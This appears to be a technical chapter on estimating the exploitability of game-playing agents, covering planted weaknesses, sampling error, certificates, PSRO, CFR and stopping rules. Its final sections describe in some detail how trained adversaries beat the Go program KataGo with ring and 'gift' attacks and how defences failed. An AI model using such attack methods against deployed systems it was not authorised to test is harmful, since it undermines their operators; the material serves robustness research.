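In a large game, one can instead weaken a policy on purpose and check whether the exploiter finds the weakness. For example, in one Kuhn poker equilibrium, player 1 calls a bet with a queen two thirds of the time. If player 1 always folds the queen to a bet instead, it still earns the same against an equilibrium opponent, who bluffs just often enough to make calling and folding equally good. But NashConv rises from 0 to 4/18, or about 0.22 chips per game, because player 2 can now bluff with every jack. An exploiter that finds less than 0.22 has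 missed some or all of the weakness.

Planting a weakness in a policy can test an exploiter even when nobody can compute the exact gain, because whoever plants the weakness knows a way to exploit it. Playing that counter-strategy against the weakened policy gives a lower bound on the true gain. If the exploiter earns less than this bound, it falls short of the true gain by at least the difference.

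In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) used a similar set-up to study how an agent adapts to weak opponents. They trained a poker agent partly against hand-written opponents with flaws such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously, then tested it on flawed opponents it had not met. The agent had to work out each opponent's flaw from earlier hands instead of training against that opponent alone, so the results do not calibrate an exploitability estimate. They do show why the unit of measurement matters. In Kuhn poker, the agent's average winnings from the unfamiliar opponents looked flat during training, but they rose steadily when measured as a share of what a best response would have won from each opponent. Opponents with small flaws offered few chips, so progress against them barely moved the average. For the same reason, it is better to report the share found for each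 planted weakness than one total.

The flaws should vary in how often they come up and how many moves it takes to exploit them. An exploiter that finds every common flaw may easily miss a rare one. In the earlier matching pennies example, chance opens the branch once in a thousand games, so an exploiter that trains for a million games reaches it about a thousand times, and exploiting the flaw there raises the average payoff by only 0.002.

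If an exploiter fails to find a planted weakness, that is strong evidence that it is too weak. Finding the weakness is weaker evidence that the exploiter is strong enough, because people plant flaws they can think of, and training may leave different kinds of flaws.

### Gain against exploiter budget

Plotting the exploiter's gain against its training budget shows whether the exploiter was still improving when training stopped. One long run is enough if the exploiter plays test games at regular intervals. Suppose it gains 0.10 after a million steps, 0.14 after two million, 0.16 after four million and 0.17 after eight million. Each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so if the pattern continued, the gain would level off at about 0.18. If the gain were still rising by 0.04 with every doubling, the last value would depend mostly on when training stopped.

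Some published estimates use only one training budget for the exploiters. *NashPG* trained each exploiter for 10,000 updates, while the agents being tested had trained for 250,000. Giving every exploiter the same budget makes the comparison between agents fairer, but it doesn't show how much higher the estimates would be if the exploiters had trained for longer.

The exploiter's strength depends on its search budget as well as on how long it trains. In the card and dice games in *Approximate Exploitability*, the number of simulations per move had a very large effect on the exploiter, while changes to the network's architecture made little difference. A curve over training steps can therefore level off because the search is too shallow, even though more simulations would improve the exploiter.

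A plateau also doesn't rule out a later discovery. In Go, the same method found a way to beat the agent however much the agent searched before each move, but it took longer when the agent searched more. A budget large enough to find the weakness at one search setting could have been too small at another. An exploiter that loses every game, as in chess, also produces a flat curve.

The budget needed to find an exploit gives information that exploitability does not. A chess agent that loses only to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as an agent that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. *Approximate Exploitability* points out that the two agents differ in how much training it takes to beat them.

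### Agreement with head-to-head play

If estimated exploitability is informative, agents with lower estimates should generally do better in matches. Rudolph and colleagues note that in complex games, even policies that are not quite at equilibrium tend to beat other opponents reliably. *NashPG* uses matches as a check in liar's dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em. In each of the three, its agent played a match of 1,024 games against each of four other agents. Its average payoff was positive in all twelve matches, although two of the averages were within one standard deviation of zero. The paper finds that the agents rank in broadly the same order in these matches as they do by estimated exploitability, and takes this as some evidence that the estimates are informative.

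The agreement concerns only the order of the agents, which would be the same if the exploiter had found a tenth of the true value for every agent. The exploiter also had the same network architecture as the agents it tested, and several of those agents had also learned with PPO. The exploiter and the agents may therefore share blind spots that neither the exploiter nor the matches would reveal.

Disagreement between an exploitability estimate and head-to-head results does not prove that the estimate is wrong, since a policy close to equilibrium may win little from weak players. In *Approximate Exploitability*, a nearly perfect Leduc poker policy computed with CFR+ won 0.72 chips per game against a highly exploitable A2C agent, about 30% of what a best response would have won.

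### Sampling error and selection

An exploiter's measured gain is an average over a limited number of episodes, so it can be too high by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error using only the range of the payoffs. If each of n independent episodes pays between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − p, the measured average is within

(b − a) × √(ln(2/p) / 2n)

of the true average. For payoffs between −1 and 1, 10,000 episodes and p = 0.05, the margin is about 0.027. A measured gain of 0.02 would then be compatible with no gain at all. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so it is 0.086 for 1,000 episodes and 0.0027 for a million. Confirming the gain of 0.002 from the rare branch would take about 1.8 million.

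In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is the sum of two such averages, one for each seat. With 10,000 episodes per seat, the margin for NashConv is 0.027 × √2, or about 0.038. The margin for exploitability is half that.

Hoeffding's margin is safe but often wider than necessary, because it allows for the most variable payoffs the range permits. A margin based on the observed standard deviation is usually narrower, but it can be too narrow if large payoffs are so rare that the sample contains none. In limit hold'em, where a single game has a standard deviation of about 5,000 milliblinds, 10,000 games give a margin of about 98 milliblinds. Reducing the margin to 1 milliblind would take about 96 million games.

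Comparing policies on the same random events reduces the noise. In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) repeatedly had to determine which of two bids would earn more. Testing both bids against the same randomly drawn rivals reduced the number of samples they needed from 200,000 to 10,000. Similarly, in poker, the exploiter and the policy it replaces can play the same deals. The margin should then be calculated from the standard deviation of the differences, because Hoeffding's formula doesn't account for the reduced noise.

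None of these margins is valid for an exploiter chosen because it did best on the same episodes, and the error can be large. In *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023) searched for a bidder's best response in a two-stage auction where the other two bidders already played their equilibrium policies. The true gain was therefore zero, but with few simulated auctions, their estimate of it was far too high.

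If measuring the chosen exploiter again on fresh episodes takes too much compute, dividing p by the number of candidates widens the margin enough to cover all of them at once. For 10,000 episodes, the margin rises from 0.027 to 0.035 with ten candidates and to 0.046 with a thousand. Every saved checkpoint of an exploiter counts as a candidate if it could have been chosen.

### Upper bounds from partly explored games

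To show that a policy has low exploitability, one needs an upper bound, which must cover every possible deviation, including those nobody has tried. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, obtain one without visiting the whole game tree. They expand part of the tree and replace each unexplored branch with a lower and an upper limit on what each player could earn there. A player's deviation gain is then at most

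When some branches of the game are unexplored, an upper bound on a player's gain from deviating is its best-response payoff minus its current payoff, with every unexplored branch assigned the upper limit on the player's payoff in the first term and the lower limit in the second.

Zhang and Sandholm call the explored part, together with the policies, a *certificate*. The bound holds no matter how the players behave in the unexplored branches, and checking it takes time proportional to the size of the explored part.

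For example, suppose two players are at equilibrium in the explored part of a zero-sum game, which is worth 0 to both. A chance event leads to the one unexplored branch in 1% of games, and the payoffs there are between −1 and 1. Player 1's best response earns at most 0.01 on average, and its current policy earns at least −0.01, so NashConv is at most 0.02. But if a player could choose to enter the branch, the bound could be as large as the payoffs there, and someone would have to explore the branch.

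To build a certificate in a two-player zero-sum game, the algorithm repeatedly solves the part of the game it has explored and expands the branches that the players would enter if both were optimistic about them. The table shows how much of the game it had to explore before the upper bound reached zero.

| Game | States | Share in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel (a bidding game), six cards each, bids visible | 2.0 million | 1.1% |
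| Goofspiel, six cards each, bids hidden | 2.0 million | 13.3% |
| Goofspiel, five cards each, bids hidden, prizes in random order | 8.5 million | 21.7% |
| Leduc poker with 13 ranks | 3.6 million | 9.4% |

This version of Leduc poker allows unlimited raises, so the game is infinite. The state count in the table includes only states with up to 12 raises in a row, and the algorithm never needed to search past that limit.

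Some games have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm give the example of repeated matching pennies in which player 2 learns player 1's choice after each round, but player 1 never learns player 2's. Any certificate for this game with a small ε must contain almost the whole game tree.

A larger obstacle for trained agents is that the algorithm chooses the policies as well as the part of the tree to explore. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest part that would certify a given policy. One could include every state that a player could reach by deviating while the others keep their policies. But a neural network usually gives every legal action a nonzero probability, so this would include the whole game. One could leave out branches that are rarely reached no matter which player deviates, but the bound would be looser.

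The method also needs correct payoff limits for every unexplored branch, and its experiments assume exact probabilities for chance events. It must be able to examine any state on request, whereas many simulators can only play games from the beginning. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, remove the last two requirements. They estimate chance probabilities from complete games and widen the payoff limits to allow for the error. At a chance event with m outcomes that has come up k times, they widen the limits in each direction by the range of possible payoffs from there on multiplied by

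√((m ln 2 + ln(t²Cn)) / 2k),

where t is the number of games played so far, C is the number of chance events in the explored part and n is the number of players.

Suppose a simulator has played 10,000 two-player games and found 100 chance events. The limits widen in each direction by 35% of the payoff range for a two-outcome event that came up 100 times, and by 3.5% for one that came up in every game. With this widening, all the limits are correct at once with probability at least 1 − 2/t².

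Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method with this kind of guarantee can shrink the bound faster than √(ln t / t), where t is the number of games played. At that rate, halving the bound takes slightly more than four times as many games. In their experiments on Goofspiel and Leduc poker, the bound fell below the full payoff range, just enough to be informative, before the number of games played reached the number of states. With more than two players, or in general-sum games, their algorithm bounds the coarse correlated gap rather than NashConv.

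### Upper bounds in auctions

In auctions, both valuations (what an item is worth to a bidder) and bids can take any value in a range, so no program can try every one. Many algorithms therefore search a simplified set of bids, which can lead to what Bosshard and colleagues call *false precision*. If the only bid allowed is zero, every algorithm will report a perfect equilibrium, because bidders have no other bid to switch to. Bosshard and colleagues avoid this by finding candidate policies with a fast, simplified search, then checking them against the full range of bids.

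The limit on the gain must hold for every valuation a bidder might have. Testing more valuations cannot guarantee this, because the largest gain could lie between two of them. But for a fixed bid, a bidder's expected payoff is a linear function of its valuation. The best-response payoff is the highest of these lines at each valuation, so it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. If the candidate policy makes the same bid throughout an interval of valuations, its own payoff is also a straight line there, and the gap between the two lines is largest at one end of the interval. The gain anywhere in the interval is therefore no greater than the larger of the gains at its two ends.

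Suppose a bidder's only rival has a valuation drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and bids half of it. The highest bid wins and the winner pays its own bid. The best bid for a bidder with valuation v is v/2, which earns v²/2 on average. The candidate policy divides the valuations into ten equal intervals and bids half the lower end of each. For valuations between 0.5 and 0.6, it bids 0.25 and wins half the time. At 0.5 it earns an average of 0.125, the most possible. At 0.6 it earns 0.175, when 0.18 is possible. No bidder in this interval can gain more than 0.005 by changing its bid, and the same limit applies to the other nine intervals. With twenty intervals, the limit would be 0.00125.

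The proof assumes that bidders' valuations are bounded and independent of one another, and that a bidder's payoff is the value of what it wins minus what it pays. Independence excludes, for example, oil companies that bid on the same field using related estimates of its size. Where these conditions fail, Bosshard and colleagues compute an estimate instead of a bound. The bound also relies on accurate best-response payoffs at the ends of each interval, which have to be found by searching over bids. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of bundles of goods that bidders value, so ten intervals for each of six bundles produce a million cells.

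Auctions with several stages are harder, because bids in one stage reveal information that affects the next. Pieroth and colleagues verify candidate policies for such games by dividing observations and actions into a grid, simulating many games and finding the best response on the grid. They prove that the result is an upper bound on the gain from any continuous, non-random policy whose actions don't change too abruptly. The proof applies only in the limit of an infinitely fine grid and infinitely many simulations.

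The proof also assumes that the other players' policies and the signals they receive respond smoothly, and that payoffs have no jumps. Pieroth and colleagues show why these assumptions are needed with a two-player game in which the first player earns 1 if it chooses exactly √2 and −1 otherwise. No grid of ordinary fractions contains √2, so the method reports a best-response payoff of −1 however fine the grid. Auctions of indivisible goods also violate the assumptions, since a slightly higher bid can change who wins. The method still worked well in the two-stage auction where the true gain was zero, but its estimate was too high with few simulations and fell below zero with many simulations on a coarse grid. The result at any finite setting is therefore an estimate and not a guaranteed upper bound.

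## Following the measure during training and deciding when to stop

A training run produces thousands of policies, but each exploitability value describes only one policy. Anyone following training must therefore choose whether to measure the *last iterate* (the policy at the latest training step), the *average policy* over all steps so far or, if training builds a population, a mixture of its members. In the same run, one of these can approach equilibrium while another makes no progress.

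### Which policy converges

*Fictitious play*, a method from 1951, is an extreme case. At each step, every player plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past policies. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock and, when two actions are equally good, switch to the one they didn't just play. They play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and so on. The policy at each step is a single action, so the last iterate always has an exploitability of 1. The average policy's exploitability after t steps is 1/t.

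The table shows which policy converges under the main families of methods that Rudolph and colleagues review.

| Method | How it updates | What converges to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Best response to the average of past policies | Average policy |
| Double oracle | Best response to an equilibrium among past policies | Equilibrium mixture of the population |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | Reduces regret at each information state | Average policy |
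| Regularised policy gradients | Policy gradient with a pull towards a reference policy | Last iterate, up to an error that depends on the pull |
| Plain policy gradients | Policy gradient alone | Generally nothing, since the last iterate tends to cycle or diverge |

These results hold for exact calculations in two-player zero-sum games. Neural networks only approximate them, so the guarantees no longer strictly apply, but the results are still a guide to which policy is worth measuring.

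A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per game, on average, if it had used the best single policy throughout instead of the sequence it actually played. If the two players' regrets are at most ε₁ and ε₂, their average policies have a NashConv of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, restate the standard bound for counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). After T iterations, a player's regret is at most

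Δ × |I| × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the payoff range, |I| is the player's number of information states and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them.

This bound is much too loose to show when to stop. In abrupt 3×3 dark Hex, which has 27.3 million information states and payoffs between −1 and 1, the bound allows a NashConv of about 7 million after 512 iterations. In tests by Rudolph and colleagues, CFR had reached an exploitability of about 0.03 by then, and fictitious play about 0.19.

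Average policies are hard to obtain with neural networks because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Wu and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer methods whose last iterate converges. With other methods, one can train a second network to imitate past play, or save snapshots and draw one at the start of each game. The second network adds errors, so the measurement should use that network rather than the ideal average.

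The last iterate can also be close to equilibrium when the opponent plays a best response at every step. Johanson, Bard and colleagues prove that, in this case, if training stops at a step chosen at random, the last iterate is within ε/p of equilibrium with probability at least 1 − p, where ε is the bound for the average policy. With p = 0.1, for example, the last iterate has at least a 90% chance of being within ten times that bound.

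The value that matters is the one for the policy people will use, whichever policy the theory favours. If a team measures the average policy and then deploys the final network, it has measured a different agent from the one it deployed.

### Population training and its two gaps

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends double oracle from single actions to trained policies. It works as follows:

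1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in which each move is the choice of a policy, and compute a mixture for each player, usually an equilibrium.
4. For each player, train a new policy against the other players' mixtures, drawing new opponents for each episode.
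5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

Implementations carry out these steps differently. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) lists several alternatives to an equilibrium in step 3, including equal weights for all policies. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways to choose policies so that a small population represents the full game well.

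The table in step 2 defines the *restricted game*, in which players can choose only policies from the population. Whenever step 3 finds an equilibrium of this game, no player can gain by switching to another policy in the population, so the gap in the restricted game is zero, however poor the population is. The gap in the full game also counts policies outside the population, and only this gap shows whether training has converged.

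In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population starts with rock and adds a best response in each round.

| Population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Restricted gap | Full-game exploitability | Lowest exploitability of any mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

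Paper beats rock, so the second equilibrium plays only paper, which loses to scissors every time. Full-game exploitability therefore does not fall until the population contains all three actions.

The last column shows what *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) calls *population exploitability*. With only rock and paper, the safest mixture plays rock a third of the time and loses at most 1/3 per game. The second round improved the population, but the restricted equilibrium always plays paper, so it is more exploitable than this mixture.

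PSRO also produces an estimate of the full-game gap without extra computation. The new policies from step 4 are exploiters of the current mixture, so their gains give a lower bound on its exploitability. But if step 4 trains them badly, the gains will be small and the run will appear to have converged.

### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

Exploitability can also rise before it falls. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a three-action game. The second action beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third tie. A population with only the first action has an exploitability of 1. Double oracle then adds the second action, which both players always choose in the new restricted equilibrium. The third action beats it by 2, so exploitability rises to 2. It falls to 0 once the third action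 is added.

In a nine-action version of this game, exploitability rose in every round except the last. McAleer and colleagues also tested PSRO on a continuous-action game where it was already known to do badly. Exploitability rose many times and took about five million episodes to return to the level of the random starting policy, so stopping earlier would have left a more exploitable policy than not training.

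Their remedy, *anytime double oracle*, computes each player's mixture assuming the opponent can use any policy in the full game, which gives the least exploitable mixture of the population's policies. In the three-action example, this mixture plays the first action two thirds of the time and the second one third, so exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3 instead of rising to 2. Exploitability cannot rise with this method, because the previous mixture is still available after new policies join.

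Computing the two mixtures also gives their duality gap, which equals NashConv, so the algorithm can stop when the gap falls below a chosen ε.

Each round has to add a policy that is not yet in the population. If the population contains only rock and paper, the safest mixture loses 1/3 on average to both paper and scissors. If the algorithm then chose paper as its best response, the population would not change and exploitability would stay at 1/3.

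In large games, repeatedly finding the best opponent takes too much computation. *Anytime PSRO* trains one exploiter continuously while adjusting the mixture to do better against it. Because the exploiter is imperfect, exploitability is no longer guaranteed not to rise, but it rarely did in the experiments. Anytime PSRO did better than PSRO in Goofspiel with 13 cards. In Leduc poker with neural networks, its exploitability curve was much smoother than PSRO's, but its results were about as good.

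### Plateaus, floors and oscillation

When an exploitability curve levels off above zero, training has stopped making progress, but not necessarily because the method has reached its limit. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that NashConv fell faster at first under PSRO and a parallel version of it than under neural fictitious self-play, but levelled off at a higher value. They suspected that the parallel version suffered from training against outdated copies of other policies, and thought that mixing whole policies gave less precise control late in the game than learning an average policy. The parallel version's best setting may also have contributed to the higher value, since it spread at least 40% of the probability evenly over the population, including a policy that played at random.

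Weak best responses can also cause a plateau. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that reinforcement learning may fail to find a good response, especially in complex tasks. The new policies then add little, and the mixture stops improving. This may explain another result from McAleer and colleagues. When they used a simple form of reinforcement learning to learn the best responses in Leduc poker, both PSRO and Anytime PSRO ended far above the exploitability CFR can reach.

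One can test for this by training a single response for, say, ten times as long as usual. If it gains clearly more against the mixture than the ordinary responses do, those responses are limiting the run's progress.

Regularised policy gradients can level off for a different reason. An entropy bonus rewards random behaviour, so training settles where the bonus balances the payoffs. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth action, forfeiting, which loses 1 to each of the others and ties with itself. In equilibrium, nobody forfeits. With an entropy coefficient of α, the agents settle on forfeiting with probability

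f = e^(−1/α) / (3 + e^(−1/α)).

The agents choose rock, paper and scissors equally often, so an opponent who always plays rock breaks even except when an agent forfeits, and gains f on average. Exploitability therefore levels off at 0.043 for α = 0.5 and at 0.002 for α = 0.2. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no such floor, because its equilibrium is already as random as possible.

More generally, where the bonus and the payoffs balance, a player with m actions can gain at most α ln m by changing a single decision. With nine actions and α = 0.05, that limit is 0.11. In a longer game, these gains can add up over a player's decisions. Lowering α late in training tests whether the bonus is causing a plateau. If it is, exploitability should start falling again. But if α is too low, the policies may start to cycle.

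A curve that moves up and down may reflect real changes in the policy or noise in the measurement. Measuring one checkpoint several times with new exploiters shows how large the noise is. If the changes are real, it helps to plot the measure for the average policy as well. When the average policy improves while the last iterate oscillates, the agents are probably cycling, and the average is the better policy to use.

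The curve can stay flat while play cycles. In the fictitious play example, the last iterate's exploitability stayed at 1 even though the actions kept changing.

### Solving a simplified game too well

Exploitability can also rise late in training. Johanson and colleagues found this in 2011 with limit hold'em policies trained with CFR on simplified games, where players cannot tell similar hands apart. The policies' exploitability in the full game fell early on, then rose steadily with further training.

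In 2012, Johanson and colleagues measured the effect in two simplified games of about 57 million information states each. One sorted hands into 10 groups in each betting round and retained the groups from earlier rounds. The other used 9,000 groups but discarded the earlier ones. The table gives exploitability in the full game, in milliblinds per game.

| Simplified game | Lowest value during CFR | Final value with CFR | Trained against an unrestricted opponent |
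|---|---|---|---|
| 10 groups | 277 | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 groups | 241 | 289 | 61 |

The increases of 28 and 48 milliblinds are substantial compared with a strong professional's target of 50. Johanson and colleagues compare the effect to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. In the simplified game, the opponent can't tell the hands in a group apart either, so training increasingly adapts the policy to a limitation that real opponents don't have.

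The last column comes from CFR-BR, which restricts only the player it is training. The opponent can distinguish every hand and mostly plays a best response. Anytime double oracle also lets the opponent go beyond the restricted game. The CFR-BR policies were no more detailed than the CFR policies, but their exploitability was 70% and 79% lower than the final CFR values. Most of the weakness in the CFR policies therefore came from the training opponent rather than from grouping the hands.

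CFR-BR produced a policy small enough to fit on a floppy disk, with an exploitability of 218. Both CFR policies in the table were more exploitable, although they were much larger.

The less exploitable CFR-BR policies lost to the final CFR policies from the same simplified games by about 17 to 26 milliblinds per game, so a team that chose between them by playing matches would have kept the more exploitable ones.

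Local best response (LBR) tests of no-limit poker programs showed that training with only a few bet sizes carries the same risk, so the measurement has to use the full game.

### A stopping rule

A useful stopping threshold can be based on the loss that people can accept. Suppose an agent will play 1,000 games a day for a dollar per point, taking each seat equally often, and its owner can accept losing $20 a day to the worst possible opponent. The threshold is then an exploitability of 0.02 points per game. Before training starts, it is worth checking that the margin of sampling error is well below this threshold and that the entropy bonus will not keep exploitability above it.

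A single reading below 0.02 is not enough reason to stop training, because it may be a lucky measurement or a brief dip in an oscillating curve. A reasonable rule is to require three consecutive readings below the threshold, taken at irregular intervals, because evenly spaced readings could all fall at the same point in a cycle.

Each checkpoint needs new exploiters. An exploiter trained against an earlier checkpoint learned to beat a different policy, so its gain may fall simply because the agent has changed. McAleer and colleagues trained their exploiters from scratch in the games where they estimated exploitability. However, they used the same learning settings as for the best responses in training, so the exploiters may have missed the same weaknesses as those responses.

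Old exploiters are worth keeping. Retesting them takes only some extra games and no training. If one that had stopped winning starts winning again, the agent has probably returned to an old weakness.

Once measured exploitability stays below 0.02, the candidate policy should be tested with a much larger search that uses more exploiters and trains each for longer. If this search finds a gain that puts exploitability at 0.035, the policy has failed the test, and the routine exploiters were too weak to find the flaw. Training can continue with the successful exploiter among the opponents, but later checkpoints also need stronger routine measurements.

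If the curve rises late in training, or the budget runs out first, an earlier checkpoint may be better than the last one. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest estimate is risky, because its exploiters may have failed to find its weaknesses. It is safer to run the larger search on the best few checkpoints and keep the one with the lowest result.

### How often to measure

How often to measure depends mainly on how long a measurement takes compared with training. For the board games in the exp-a-spiel package, computing an exact value takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Measuring every half million steps of a ten-million-step run therefore adds 10 to 30 minutes, which is acceptable when training takes hours.

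In limit hold'em, by contrast, measuring exploitability can take far more computation than training. The CFR run with 10 groups reached its lowest exploitability after 45 minutes on a 48-core machine, or about 1.5 processor-days. An exact measurement with the 2011 method took 76 processor-days, about fifty times as much. When measurement takes this much computation, it makes sense to save many checkpoints and measure only a few.

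Learned exploiters fall in between. In the *NashPG* experiments, each exploiter trained for 4% as many updates as the agents. If each update takes the same compute, measuring ten checkpoints with one exploiter each takes 40% as much compute as the run. Training a separate exploiter for each seat, or using several seeds, would quickly make measurement take more compute than training the agents.

Eleven measurements can cover a thousandfold increase in training if each is taken at double the step count of the last, for example at 1, 2, 4 and 8 million steps. Measuring less often later in training loses little because progress usually slows. If exploitability falls in proportion to 1/√T, each doubling of training lowers it by only about 30%. If one reading is higher than the last, saved checkpoints from between the two can show where the rise began.

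## Strategies that the search for a best response misses

A search can use several exploiters, train each for a long time and still estimate exploitability as near zero when a winning strategy exists. It is more likely to miss that strategy if it gets little guidance on the way to it. A small invented game shows the worst case.

### One losing sequence in a million

An opponent makes ten moves against a frozen policy, with four options for each move. The policy loses to one exact sequence of ten moves and draws against every other. A draw is worth 0 and a win is worth 1, so a best response gains 1, the most the game allows.

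There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. An exploiter that plays at random for 100,000 episodes finds the losing one with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,048,576)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.09.

In 91% of searches, estimated exploitability is zero although the true value is as high as possible. A 95% chance of success takes about 3.1 million episodes, and each extra move in the sequence quadruples that number.

Learning does not help here, because nine correct moves followed by a wrong one lead to the same draw as ten wrong ones. If the score rose a little with each correct move, an exploiter could work out the sequence one move at a time, in 40 episodes or fewer.

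The usual margins of error don't reveal a missed strategy either. If the random exploiter wins none of 100,000 episodes, its true win rate is below 0.003% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that exploiter, so a best response could still win more often.

An exact calculation would find the flaw quickly, since the game has only about 1.4 million positions. In games too large for that, whether a search finds a flaw depends largely on how isolated the flaw is. Real flaws may be less isolated than this one. A network that misjudges one position often misjudges similar ones, so many sequences may lead to the same flaw, and an exploiter may get some reward for coming close. Attacks on the Go program KataGo show how much searching it can take to find such a flaw.

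### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go by self-play. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and its strength depends on the number of *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is stronger than the best humans above about 128 visits. The paper also describes training an opponent that loses to human amateurs but beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

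The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They froze KataGo and trained a much smaller network, the *adversary*, on games against it. The adversary made only legal moves. It searched with 600 visits per move, using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so it trained first against an early, weak version and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the latest network playing without search, the team raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits. The adversary could learn even from games it lost, because KataGo's training method also teaches a network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board.

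The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, much like the earlier Go scoring exploit. Training it took 20 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A team that stopped there might have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

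Repeating the search against the patched KataGo found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. KataGo does better with more search per move, but at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

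If the adversary does equally well as black and as white, its 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47, where a win counts as 1 and the maximum exploitability is 0.5.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other Go programs.

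A person can learn the flaw as a general idea and exploit it in new games, so it is not limited to a single sequence of moves. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and analysing games with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before. Strong players had little reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

The adversary's progress shows what a smaller budget would have missed. These are its results against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits:

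| GPU-days of training | Share of KataGo's training compute | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 65% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 96% |

The adversary first beat KataGo without search after 164 GPU-days, before it had learned to attack rings. Its win rate at 4,096 visits later rose sharply, but its losing margin had already been shrinking gradually. In games with scores, it therefore helps to record an exploiter's margin as well as its wins, because the margin can reveal progress that a flat win rate doesn't show.

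### Defences that stopped only known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against a KataGo network using 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

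In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own, which by then had been running for longer and included more positions. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they processed the board mainly in small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this caused the trouble with large rings.

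All three defences failed. The compute column gives the adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the defended network's training compute.

| Defence | Visits | Attack | Compute | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | Ring | 10% | 97% |
| Added positions, to December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| Added positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 13% | 65% |
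| Added positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 9% | 75% |
| Added positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Ring | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | Ring | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Ring | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 467% | 78% |

(The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues gave 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.)

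The transformer's 467% looks high mainly because that program trained for only 563 GPU-days. Adapting the original adversary to it took about 409 additional GPU-days. The result shows that convolution is not the sole cause of the weakness, but it does not show that a transformer can be attacked with little compute.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prevents the recapture. All the other attacks in the table target rings. To a human, these versions hardly differ, and all are easy to stop. A player can stop several of them by capturing the stones inside the ring first, and can stop the one that won 81% of its games by not filling the last empty point next to their own stones. KataGo learned to resist each version it met but did not learn to handle rings in general.

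The nine-round experiment also shows that a failed search can make a network look more robust than it is. The adversaries trained in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against their target networks, but the final adversary later beat all three networks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that these networks were no more robust than the last one.

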